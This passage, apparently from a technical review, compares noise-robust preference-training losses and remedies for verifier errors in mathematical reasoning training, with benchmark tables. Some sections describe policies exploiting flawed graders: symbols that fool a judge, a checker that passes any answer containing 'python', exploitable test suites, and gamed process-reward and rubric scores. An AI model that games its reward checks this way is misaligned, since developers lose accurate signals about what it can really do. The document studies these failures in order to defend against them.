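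Liang and colleagues randomly flipped labels in a dataset of Reddit post summaries and had GPT-4 compare the trained model's summaries with the dataset's preferred ones. When 40% of the labels were flipped, Mistral-7B's win rate was 49.6% with DPO, 49.4% with conservative DPO, 52.6% with robust DPO and 75.8% with ROPO. ROPO also led DPO by 16 points without any added flips, so a large part of its advantage may be mostly unrelated to the added noise.

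An ablation on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chat preferences, measures the effect of each part of ROPO. With 40% of the labels flipped, ordinary DPO scored 82.7%, the new loss alone 86.3%, and the loss with discarding 88.1%. Liang and colleagues call discarding the most effective part, but the loss added 3.6 points and discarding only 1.8. A further step replaces discarded pairs with new ones, in which a response freshly sampled from the policy is always labeled the loser. That step lowered the score slightly, to 87.7%, and would be risky in mathematics, where the fresh response may be correct.

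Another approach, FA-DPO, estimates the probability that each pair's label is reversed. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, use this estimate in place of q in the exact likelihood. A logistic regression predicts the probability from the two responses' lengths, likelihoods and implicit rewards. A pair with a predicted probability of 0.5 has no effect on the policy, and above 0.5 training favors the response labeled as worse. After a warm-up period, training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy.

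Xu and colleagues tested the method by flipping labels according to the content of each pair rather than at random. With 40% of UltraFeedback labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B ranked 65.0% of clean test pairs correctly after ordinary DPO and 78.9% after FA-DPO. The best of the other methods compared reached 66.6%. The test favours FA-DPO because a logistic model also chose which labels to flip, and length predicted its choices well. A verifier's errors may depend on a notation or phrase that these features don't capture.

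### Three methods from 2026

CompassDPO uses the policy's own margins to identify labels that may be wrong. After the first 30% of training, it mixes the loss for the swapped label into the loss for the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins, up to a fixed budget. It then partly caps the highest losses, which limits the influence of hard pairs without discarding them.

Liu and colleagues trained four models on 27,000 safety comparisons with their original labels. For Qwen2.5-7B, one automatic judge classified 20.6% of responses as unsafe after DPO, 31.8% after conservative DPO, 4.5% after robust DPO and 1.6% after CompassDPO. The rate was 2.0% after Dr. DPO, a loss that guards against worst-case noise without identifying individual errors. CompassDPO's corrections to individual pairs therefore added little over Dr. DPO on the original labels, although Liu and colleagues report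 that CompassDPO's advantage is clearest when additional labels are flipped.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) introduces RW-DPO, which gives every pair a reliability between 0 and 1. A value of 1 means that the label is trustworthy, ½ that it carries no information, and 0 that it is reversed. A penalty keeps most pairs at exactly 1, and a pair's reliability falls only when the policy contradicts the label strongly relative to the typical spread of margins.

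They also prove a limit on what any such method can detect, which arises because clean Bradley–Terry labels are themselves random. Even if the true margin between two responses is known, the best possible test of whether a single label is reversed is wrong 27% of the time for a margin of 1 and 5% of the time for a margin of 3. This limit matters less for a maths problem with a definite answer, where the difficulty is that the policy may not know which response is right.

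*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) adds a third possibility, a tie. It divides each pair's training signal between a loss that follows the label, one that reverses it, and one that pulls the margin towards zero. A large positive margin puts most of the weight on the first loss, a large negative margin puts most of it on the second, and a margin near the average increases the weight on the third. The method measures margins relative to their average, so it treats a pair with a below-average margin as somewhat suspect even if the policy ranks the pair as labelled. Training starts with ordinary DPO. Without this warm-up and a check on confidence, the method did slightly worse than DPO.

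Luo and colleagues compared several of these losses under the same conditions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on about 20,000 UltraFeedback comparisons with randomly flipped labels, using three seeds, and gave conservative and robust DPO the true flip rate. A reward model then compared each policy's responses with those of a policy trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels:

| Loss | No flips | 10% flips | 20% flips | 30% flips |
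|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO performed worse than no correction at every flip rate, which would make sense if it counts the noise twice. The performance of the two newest methods hardly changed as the noise increased, but they also beat ordinary DPO when no flips were added. Some of that gain may come from errors already in the original labels.

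Detecting flipped labels cannot explain PLC-DPO's result. About 11% of its training signal went to the reversed direction, but Luo and colleagues found that this correction fell on flipped pairs no more often than on sound ones. Cho and colleagues got a more favourable result in their own test, which corrupted 20% of the labels. PLC-DPO gave a flipped pair a higher reversal weight than an unflipped one 73% of the time, but the corrupted pairs were hard ones rather than random ones. RW-DPO's corrections were concentrated on flipped pairs, but it flagged only 30% of them, along with 11–13% of the sound pairs. PLC-DPO and RW-DPO still had almost equal win rates, so accurate detection mattered less than some other effect of these losses, perhaps that they limit overfitting.

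### Correcting the marks in reinforcement learning

RLVR scores each response separately, so a correction can use the verifier's error rates, ε and δ, instead of a reversal rate for pairs. Cai and colleagues derive two such corrections. Their backward correction replaces a mark R, which is 1 or 0, with

(R − ε) / (1 − ε − δ)

If the verifier passes 10% of incorrect responses (ε = 0.1) and fails 20% of correct ones (δ = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for a pass and −0.14 for a failure. Averaged over the verifier's errors, a correct response then receives a reward of 1 and an incorrect one receives 0. The method needs both error rates, and it amplifies random variation when the denominator of the correction, 1 − ε − δ, is small.

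The forward correction needs only δ. It multiplies the update for a passing response by δ and the update for a failing one by δ − 1, which are 0.2 and −0.8 in the example. The multipliers average zero for correct responses and −0.7 for incorrect ones, so on average the policy learns by making incorrect responses less likely. Cai and colleagues estimate δ during training by sending a random sample of rejected responses to a small judging model.

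Neither correction would have any effect in standard GRPO. Both are linear functions of the original mark, so subtracting the group average and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels them. Cai and colleagues therefore leave out the division, and for the forward correction they also leave out the subtraction.

If errors are random, training on uncorrected marks still moves the policy in the right direction on average, but the expected update is scaled down by the factor J. The corrections change the size and variability of the updates but not their expected direction. A gain over standard GRPO could therefore come from dropping the normalisation rather than from knowing the error rates. Varying the assumed δ between 0.1 and 0.3, when the true value was 0.2, made little difference to the forward correction.

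With a real answer matcher, the forward correction raised four models' average scores on six maths benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points. The largest model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose from 41.1% to 43.1%. Using the judge only to overturn wrong rejections, without the correction, lowered the average for three of the four models, so the gain apparently did not come from better labels alone.

The gains were much larger in a test with artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in common formats and 45% of those in risky formats. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after uncorrected training and 31.9% after training with the forward correction. J was at least 0.35 for every format, so the theory of random errors predicts some improvement even without the correction.

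The backward correction offers little to DPO because the corrected marks of a passing and a failing response always differ by the same amount, 1/J. At the start of a round, using them would only have the same effect as changing the learning rate.

### Pairs in which neither response is better

Most of these losses assume that a wrong label reverses the true preference, but a single verifier error usually produces a pair in which both responses are correct or both are incorrect. Training on such a pair teaches the policy nothing about correctness, whichever response is labeled as preferred.

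How much this matters depends on the type of error. If the verifier randomly mislabels 20% of responses and the policy solves half the problems, 64% of pairs are ordered correctly, 4% are reversed, and 32% contain two responses that are both right or both wrong. Random errors are equally likely to favour either response in this last group, so their effects cancel over many pairs. These pairs add variance, but ordinary DPO needs no correction for their direction.

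Such pairs can still lead someone to choose the wrong q. It should be the share of reversed pairs among those with one correct and one incorrect response, which is 4/68, or 6%. An audit that counted every pair that wasn't sound as an error would give 36%. With q set that high, robust DPO's average loss on the sound and reversed pairs would fall without limit as the margin grew, and the policy would become overconfident.

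The log-likelihood term has no such cancellation. Whichever of two incorrect responses wins, the term trains the policy to reproduce it.

Systematic errors are harder to handle. With the checker that accepts any response containing "python", no pair is reversed, so the right value of q is zero. Conservative and robust DPO then reduce to ordinary DPO, even though many winners may be incorrect. The mistaken winners all contain the same word, so their effects add up instead of cancelling. As the policy learns to prefer the word, the margins on these pairs grow, and a method that uses margins to estimate label reliability rates these labels as increasingly reliable. A matcher that accepts "72" and rejects "seventy-two" causes the same problem by rejecting correct responses.

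Some of the newer losses can leave a pair of equals alone, but they do so only under particular conditions:

| Loss | How it can neutralise a pair | When this happens |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative and robust DPO | It can't for a single pair | Never |
| ROPO | Discarding the pair | Its loss is among the highest |
| FA-DPO | A reversal probability of 0.5 | Length, likelihood or implicit reward predicts it |
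| CompassDPO | An equal mix of both directions | The policy contradicts the label |
| RW-DPO | A reliability of ½ | The policy contradicts the label |
| PLC-DPO | The tie loss | The margin is near the average |

ROPO is poorly suited to these pairs unless it discards them, because its weight is close to its maximum when the margin is zero. FA-DPO could in principle learn that certain pairs are uninformative, but its features stay the same when the two responses are swapped, so it can't represent that only the winner contains "python".

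PLC-DPO is the only one of these methods tested directly on ties. Cho and colleagues replaced up to 30% of the UltraFeedback pairs with pairs of equally scored responses, and PLC-DPO's lead over DPO trained on the same data grew from 8.3 points to 18.5. In a separate test without added ties, removing the tie loss lowered the average win rate by only 1.4 points, compared with 7.4 for removing the reversal. Judging from the design, the equal-score pairs had no shared feature that marked the winner, so they resemble random verifier errors more than systematic ones. Luo and colleagues leave ties to future work.

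These methods are better suited to wrong answer keys, which do reverse labels. Training on other problems may lead the policy to favor the correct response despite the reversed label, and a method such as RW-DPO could then discount or reverse that label. This is less likely when the wrong key matches a mistake the policy often makes.

None of these seven papers tests its method over several rounds of training on reasoning preference pairs made by a verifier. Cai and colleagues study reasoning but not preference pairs, while the preference experiments use chat, summarisation, sentiment or safety data that the policy does not resample. The closest multi-round evidence comes from *CREAM*, where softening unreliable labels prevented the collapse on GSM8K. The policy ranked its own responses in that study, so the result may not carry over to an external verifier.

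Resetting the reference model creates a problem that doesn't appear in tests on a fixed dataset. RW-DPO, PLC-DPO and CompassDPO all need informative margins, and each reset returns the margins to zero. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, a second pass over the data raised the share of correct flags from RW-DPO from 17–42% to 24–50%, depending on the flip rate. In iterative training, the next round brings new pairs and resets the margins, so the method has to gather this evidence again. Measuring margins against the original model would preserve the evidence, but also any preference the policy had learned from earlier wrong pairs.

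## Checking, discarding and repairing preference pairs

A modified loss can only reweight existing pairs. Developers can also act before training by regrading some responses, correcting answer keys, dropping doubtful problems or writing better preferred responses. Each remedy targets a particular kind of error, and some introduce errors of a different kind.

### A second check for rejected answers

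Answer matchers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, so a second check takes the least compute when it re-marks only the rejections. Xu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter judge called TinyV for this, using 159,000 marked answers. It compares each rejected answer with the stored one and either confirms or overturns the rejection. Adding TinyV made GRPO training steps only 6% slower. A version that wrote out an analysis before each verdict gave similar scores but lengthened training from 19 hours to 54.

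| Test set | Qwen2.5-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, matcher only | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| MATH | 72.4% | 73.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| AMC | 44.6% | 43.4% | 48.2% | 53.0% |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7% | 32.4% | 38.0% | 37.0% |
| Average | 51.8% | 54.5% | 57.2% | 60.0% |

Most of the average gain comes from HardVerify-Math, which Xu and colleagues built from 250 problems on which the matcher had wrongly rejected an answer. On the other three tests, the average rose by only 0.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 1.6 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and most of the 1.6 comes from solving four more AMC problems. The matcher had also wrongly rejected answers to the training problems, so training on an ordinary problem set would probably produce a smaller gain.

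Results from other trials of second checks vary. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points over the matcher alone, though training took 25.7% longer. They gained 3.6 points on a dataset where the matcher recognised only 47% of correct answers. Cai and colleagues used a judge in the same way, but it mostly lowered scores. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge that was far more accurate than a matcher but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that TinyV's false-positive rate is unreported.

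That rate matters because a check on rejections can only turn failures into passes. It lowers δ but raises ε. Take the matcher that rejected 10.4% of correct answers on MATH-500 and accepted no wrong ones. Then add a judge that, like one in Huang and colleagues' audit, recovers 59% of the wrongly rejected answers and accepts 3% of the wrong ones:

| α | Correct losers, matcher only | Correct losers, with judge | Incorrect winners, matcher only | Incorrect winners, with judge |
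|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 9.4% | 4.2% | 0% | 3.0% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 28% | 0% | 0.3% |

This tradeoff is worthwhile on easy problems, but on hard ones the judge removes almost no correct responses from the losing side of the pairs and causes more than a fifth of the winners to be wrong.

Preference training allows a compromise because some responses can be left out of the pairs. Developers could take winners only from responses that the matcher accepts and losers only from responses that both checkers reject. In the example, this removes as many correct losers as before and adds no incorrect winners. But a problem whose correct answers the matcher always rejects still yields no sound pair. None of these trials tested this rule.

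A policy can also learn to trigger a judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers fine-tuned a judge on symbols known to fool it. Across ten runs, the average number of false positives during GRPO fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses recurred. A new search still found symbols that the fine-tuned judges accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

### Correcting answer keys and tests

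A judge that compares responses with the stored answer can't detect errors in that answer. Improved training algorithms don't seem to help either. Zhu and Kang tried five of them on wrong labels, and none did better than plain GRPO. AIME accuracy began to collapse after about 400 steps of training on wrong labels, but kept rising with clean ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that re-verifying the labels is the only remedy shown to work against wrong references.

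Checking every answer key by hand takes a lot of work, but comparing the keys with a model's answers can narrow the search. Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro solve 10,000 training problems and dropped those where its answer differed from the stored one, leaving about 9,000. This removes wrong keys, but also some hard problems that Gemini got wrong. Having people check the roughly 1,000 disputed problems would keep the hard ones whose keys are correct.

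The policy's own responses can also suggest that a stored answer is wrong. If the stored answer to the clips problem is 96 and fifteen of sixteen responses give 72, someone should check the stored answer before training on the pair. Neither method works when the stored answer contains a mistake that the models also make.

For programming tasks, the equivalent is to repair the tests. Gupta and Joshi used 16 sampled programs per task to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the expected false positives. In another study, an automated loop that ran its repairs before accepting them fixed 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60. This check matters because tests written by a model often reject correct programs.

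### Dropping problems that rarely pass

If only one response in sixteen passes, it may well be a false positive. Developers can require several passes before a problem enters the data. In the earlier example with 80% easier and 20% nearly impossible prompts, the effect at N = 16 is:

| Minimum number of passes | Pairs from harder prompts, per 1,000 prompts | Winners that are incorrect, whole dataset |
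|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 15.4% |
| 2 | 49 | 9.3% |
| 3 | 13 | 6.0% |

Requiring three passes discards 112 of the 125 pairs from harder prompts, or about 89%. Of these, 93 have an incorrect winner and 19 a correct one. The harder prompts had only 21 correct winners to begin with, so the policy loses nearly everything it could have learned from them. The winners in the remaining 13 pairs are still wrong 83% of the time, the same rate as before filtering.

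A threshold also misses errors that recur. A policy that guesses on yes-or-no questions passes half the time, and a wrong answer key that matches the policy's usual mistake marks many incorrect responses as correct.

Developers can apply the same idea to easy prompts by keeping a prompt only if several of its responses fail. With α = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, 91% of losers are correct, and requiring at least three of sixteen responses to fail removes about 71% of the pairs.

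### Weighting pairs by votes

A softer option is to keep doubtful pairs but give them less weight. Prasad, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Preference Optimization*, tried this without any answer key. The policy samples k responses to a problem, and each response counts as a vote for its final answer. A response with the most common answer becomes the winner, and one with the least common answer becomes the loser. The pair's weight is

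w = (votes for the winner's answer − votes for the loser's answer) / k

In the clips example, the winner's answer, 72, received five of the eight votes and the loser's answer, 144, received one, so the weight is (5 − 1)/8 = 0.5. The weight multiplies both the DPO term and the log-likelihood term, so the policy also imitates a doubtful winner less strongly.

Prasad and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for two rounds, with and without the weights, on the same kind of data:

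| Test | Round 1, unweighted | Round 1, weighted | Round 2, unweighted | Round 2, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, one response | 58.5% | 61.0% | 62.6% | 63.9% |
| GSM8K, vote of eight | 69.1% | 71.5% | 69.9% | 71.1% |
| MATH, one response | 15.9% | 17.4% | 18.7% | 19.7% |
| MATH, vote of eight | 25.3% | 25.7% | 25.6% | 24.6% |

Weighting helped in seven of the eight comparisons, by 0.4 to 2.5 points. After two rounds, the weighted model scored within one point of a model trained with the true answers when both were tested on a single response per problem (63.9% against 64.3% on GSM8K).

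They also tried different thresholds on MATH, dropping problems whose most common answer had too few votes. The untrained model scored 14.5%.

| Minimum vote share | Accuracy of winners minus accuracy of losers | Pairs | Score after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 points | 6,700 | 15.4% |
| 30% | 44 points | 2,400 | 16.3% |
| 50% | 57 points | 1,800 | 17.4% |
| 70% | 68 points | 700 | 14.8% |

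The accuracy gap equals the share of sound pairs minus the share of reversed ones. Multiplying it by the number of pairs gives a surplus of about 1,200 sound pairs at the loosest threshold, then 1,060, 1,030 and 480 as the threshold tightens. The score rose over the first three thresholds even though the surplus shrank slightly, which suggests that the discarded pairs had been doing some harm. At the strictest threshold, the policy probably had too little left to learn from.

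With an answer key, all passing responses have essentially the same answer, so that answer's vote share is roughly the pass rate. In the two-group example, weighting pairs by pass rate would reduce the incorrect winners' share of the total weight from 15.4% to 6.9% without dropping any problem. But the harder prompts would then have less than 3% of the weight, so the policy would still learn very little from them.

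Votes also become less informative over rounds. Training makes responses more alike, and a wrong answer that nearly all of them share gets a weight close to 1. For this reason, Prasad and colleagues raised the threshold to 70% on GSM8K and 60% on MATH in the second round.

An inaccurate verifier can still be useful if its verdicts are treated as soft weights. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which only 25% to 39% of the answers a verifier accepted were correct. Counting its verdicts as extra votes beat plain majority voting in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, but using them as a hard filter made results worse.

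### Checking the reasoning

Vote counts and answer checks can't detect bad reasoning behind a right answer. Mang and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write a rubric for each problem, listing what any sound solution must do, such as confirming that a divisor isn't zero. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Gemini's scores to grade solutions from 0 to 10 against the rubric.

They compared three ways of finding unsound solutions by F1 score, which combines precision and recall. The rubric scorer reached 0.69, a small judge with a list of common flaws reached 0.55, and a process reward model, which scores each step, reached 0.38. Of the solutions that scored 0, 98.2% were unsound, compared with 17.6% of those that scored 10, so accepting only top-scoring solutions as winners would still let in many unsound ones.

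Compared with rewarding only final answers, using the rubric score as the reward in PPO training reduced miracle steps from 175 to 50 and operations applied without checking their conditions from 232 to 113. But errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one sound solution among 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. This measure is sensitive to judging errors, because a single wrongly approved solution is enough for a problem to count. Gemini judged the solutions, and it had also written the rubrics and supplied the marks used to train the scorer. Its verdicts agreed well with experts' verdicts (F1 of 0.90) and showed no bias towards the rubric-trained model, but any flaw that Gemini consistently misses could affect the rubrics, the training marks and the evaluation.

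Rubrics are practical for iterative training because developers can reuse them. Writing a rubric takes one Gemini call per problem, whereas Mang and colleagues estimate that having Gemini mark every step of ten solutions would take about 200 calls. The scorer does not change during training, so it may undervalue valid methods that the policy starts using later. With a weak judge, rubric scores can also become less reliable during training. In medical training runs that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65%.

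Process reward models have similar problems. Gupta and Joshi cite one case in which 43% of the reward gained in training vanished when researchers rephrased the responses. In another, using such a model as the reward lowered a small policy's GSM8K score from 71.1% to 31.2%. Using the model only when every response had failed kept the policy from exploiting it. For preference pairs, a cautious approach would be to use these models only to choose among responses that already passed the answer check, so that a high step score can't make a wrong answer the winner.

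### Repairing failed solutions

Rao and colleagues propose repairing failures instead of searching for rare successes. Their method, PACE, works as follows:

1. The policy samples two responses to a problem.
2. If one passes and the other fails, they form an ordinary pair. If both pass, the problem drops out.
3. If both fail, the policy receives the problem, a failed response and the stored answer, and writes a new solution that leads to that answer.
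4. A program strips the final answer from the new solution. The policy then continues from the remaining reasoning, always choosing the most likely next word fragment. The solution survives only if the continuation produces the stored answer again.
5. The surviving solution becomes the winner. The loser is whichever failed response the policy was more likely to write.

PACE needs at most three full generations per problem, compared with sixteen for N = 16. This count leaves out the continuation in step 4, but PACE was still four to five times as fast as N = 16 in measured time. It took as long per problem as plain DPO with N = 2 for Llama-3.1-8B and about a fifth longer for Qwen3-8B.

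| Model | N = 2 | PACE | N = 16 | Pairs, N = 2 | Pairs, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.7 ± 0.5% | 22.2 ± 0.5% | 20.7 ± 0.3% | 5,246 | 6,197 |
| Qwen3-4B | 56.7 ± 0.2% | 57.5 ± 0.3% | 57.8 ± 0.3% | 3,479 | 10,717 |
| Qwen3-8B | 56.7 ± 0.4% | 57.6 ± 0.7% | 56.9 ± 0.2% | 3,403 | 9,028 |

For Llama, the improvement over N = 2 is no larger than the spread of either score, so this result doesn't by itself show that the corrections help. All three models improved, which makes a small benefit more likely, but the two Qwen models also had about three times as many pairs. With 5,000 pairs each, Llama scored 21.9% with PACE and 21.3% with N = 2. Qwen3-0.6B without its thinking mode scored 34.1% with PACE, 33.7% with N = 2 and 36.3% with N = 16. The evidence that PACE reduces computation is much stronger than the evidence that it improves accuracy.

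Rao and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time, using Llama, which scored 17.9% before training:

| Variant | Score |
|---|---|
| Full PACE | 22.2% |
| No corrections (plain N = 2) | 21.7% |
| Corrections without the check in step 4 | 21.0% |
| Random losers | 19.8% |
| Corrections written without the failed response | 18.0% |
| Supervised training on the corrections alone | 11.0% |

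Leaving out the corrections lowers the score by half a point, and each of the other changes lowers it more. When the policy writes corrections from the answer alone, almost all the benefit of training disappears, probably because the policy can invent steps that appear to justify an answer it already has. Seeing the failed attempt may keep the new solution close to a real line of reasoning. Corrected solutions are very similar to the failures they replace, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95 between their embeddings.

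The check in step 4 tests whether the reasoning leads to the stored answer, not whether either is right. If the key for the clips problem is wrongly 96, the policy can write that Natalia sold 48 and 24 clips, making 72, and then add May's 24 again. This reasoning still leads to 96 when the final answer is removed. An absurd key is harder to justify, which may be why few extra pairs came from problems whose key had been replaced by 0.

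A plausible but unsound derivation can pass in the same way. In an example from Rao and colleagues, the policy correctly finds a = 2 and z = −i and must give the modulus of a + z. It writes the sum as −1 + 2i instead of 2 − i, but both have modulus √5, so the final answer is still correct and the check misses the error. Rao and colleagues acknowledge that corrected solutions can contain minor logical errors.

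The check also applies only to corrected solutions. When one of the two original responses passes, it becomes the winner without any test of its reasoning, as in plain DPO. The mathematicians' audit found 28% of such winners unsound, but it covered only sampled responses, and Rao and colleagues report no human audit of the corrected ones. It is therefore unknown whether PACE produces sounder winners than sampling does.

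### An audit for each round

Developers can measure these errors directly, after building a round's pairs and before training on them. With N = 16, they could group the problems that yielded pairs by number of passes (1–2, 3–8, 9–13 and 14–15). They would then draw 100 problems at random from each group and take one pair per problem, since errors on the same problem tend to repeat. With N = 2, every problem that yields a pair has exactly one pass, so they would need to sample extra responses to the audited problems to group them.

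People then mark the 800 responses in random order, without knowing the verifier's verdicts or the groups. They solve each problem independently and record whether the stored answer and the response's answer are right, and whether the response's reasoning is sound. Having two people mark the same fifth of the responses would show how much markers differ in judging soundness.

The audit covers both responses in each pair, so it gives the share of each of the four kinds of pair. Weighting each group's results by the group's fraction of the dataset gives the overall figures, including the q for a noise-correcting loss.

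Checking pairs can't reveal correct answers that the matcher always rejects. To find those, the markers also need to check a sample of problems on which the matcher rejected all sixteen responses.

Checking 800 responses by hand takes about 67 hours at five minutes each. A language model can check thousands more, but people have to calibrate it. In Rao and colleagues' audit, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B judged 11.8%, 18.4% and 24.4% of accepted responses unsound in the three groups, about half the mathematicians' figures. Such a model may be good enough to track changes in the rate of unsound responses, but not to estimate the rate itself.

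The markers should also read the incorrect winners side by side. If many share a phrase, a format or an answer, developers can count how often it appears among all the round's winners and check whether it is becoming more common.

The remedy depends on the results. If many losers in the 14–15 group are correct, losers need a second check. If most winners in the 1–2 group are wrong, the developers can drop that group or have people check its winners. Wrong keys need correcting wherever they appear.

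Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own responses at the start and end of training. With iterative DPO, it is easy to repeat the measurement every round, using fresh responses and the same marking instructions. With 100 responses per group and an error share near 30%, a change of less than about 13 percentage points between two rounds could be due to chance.
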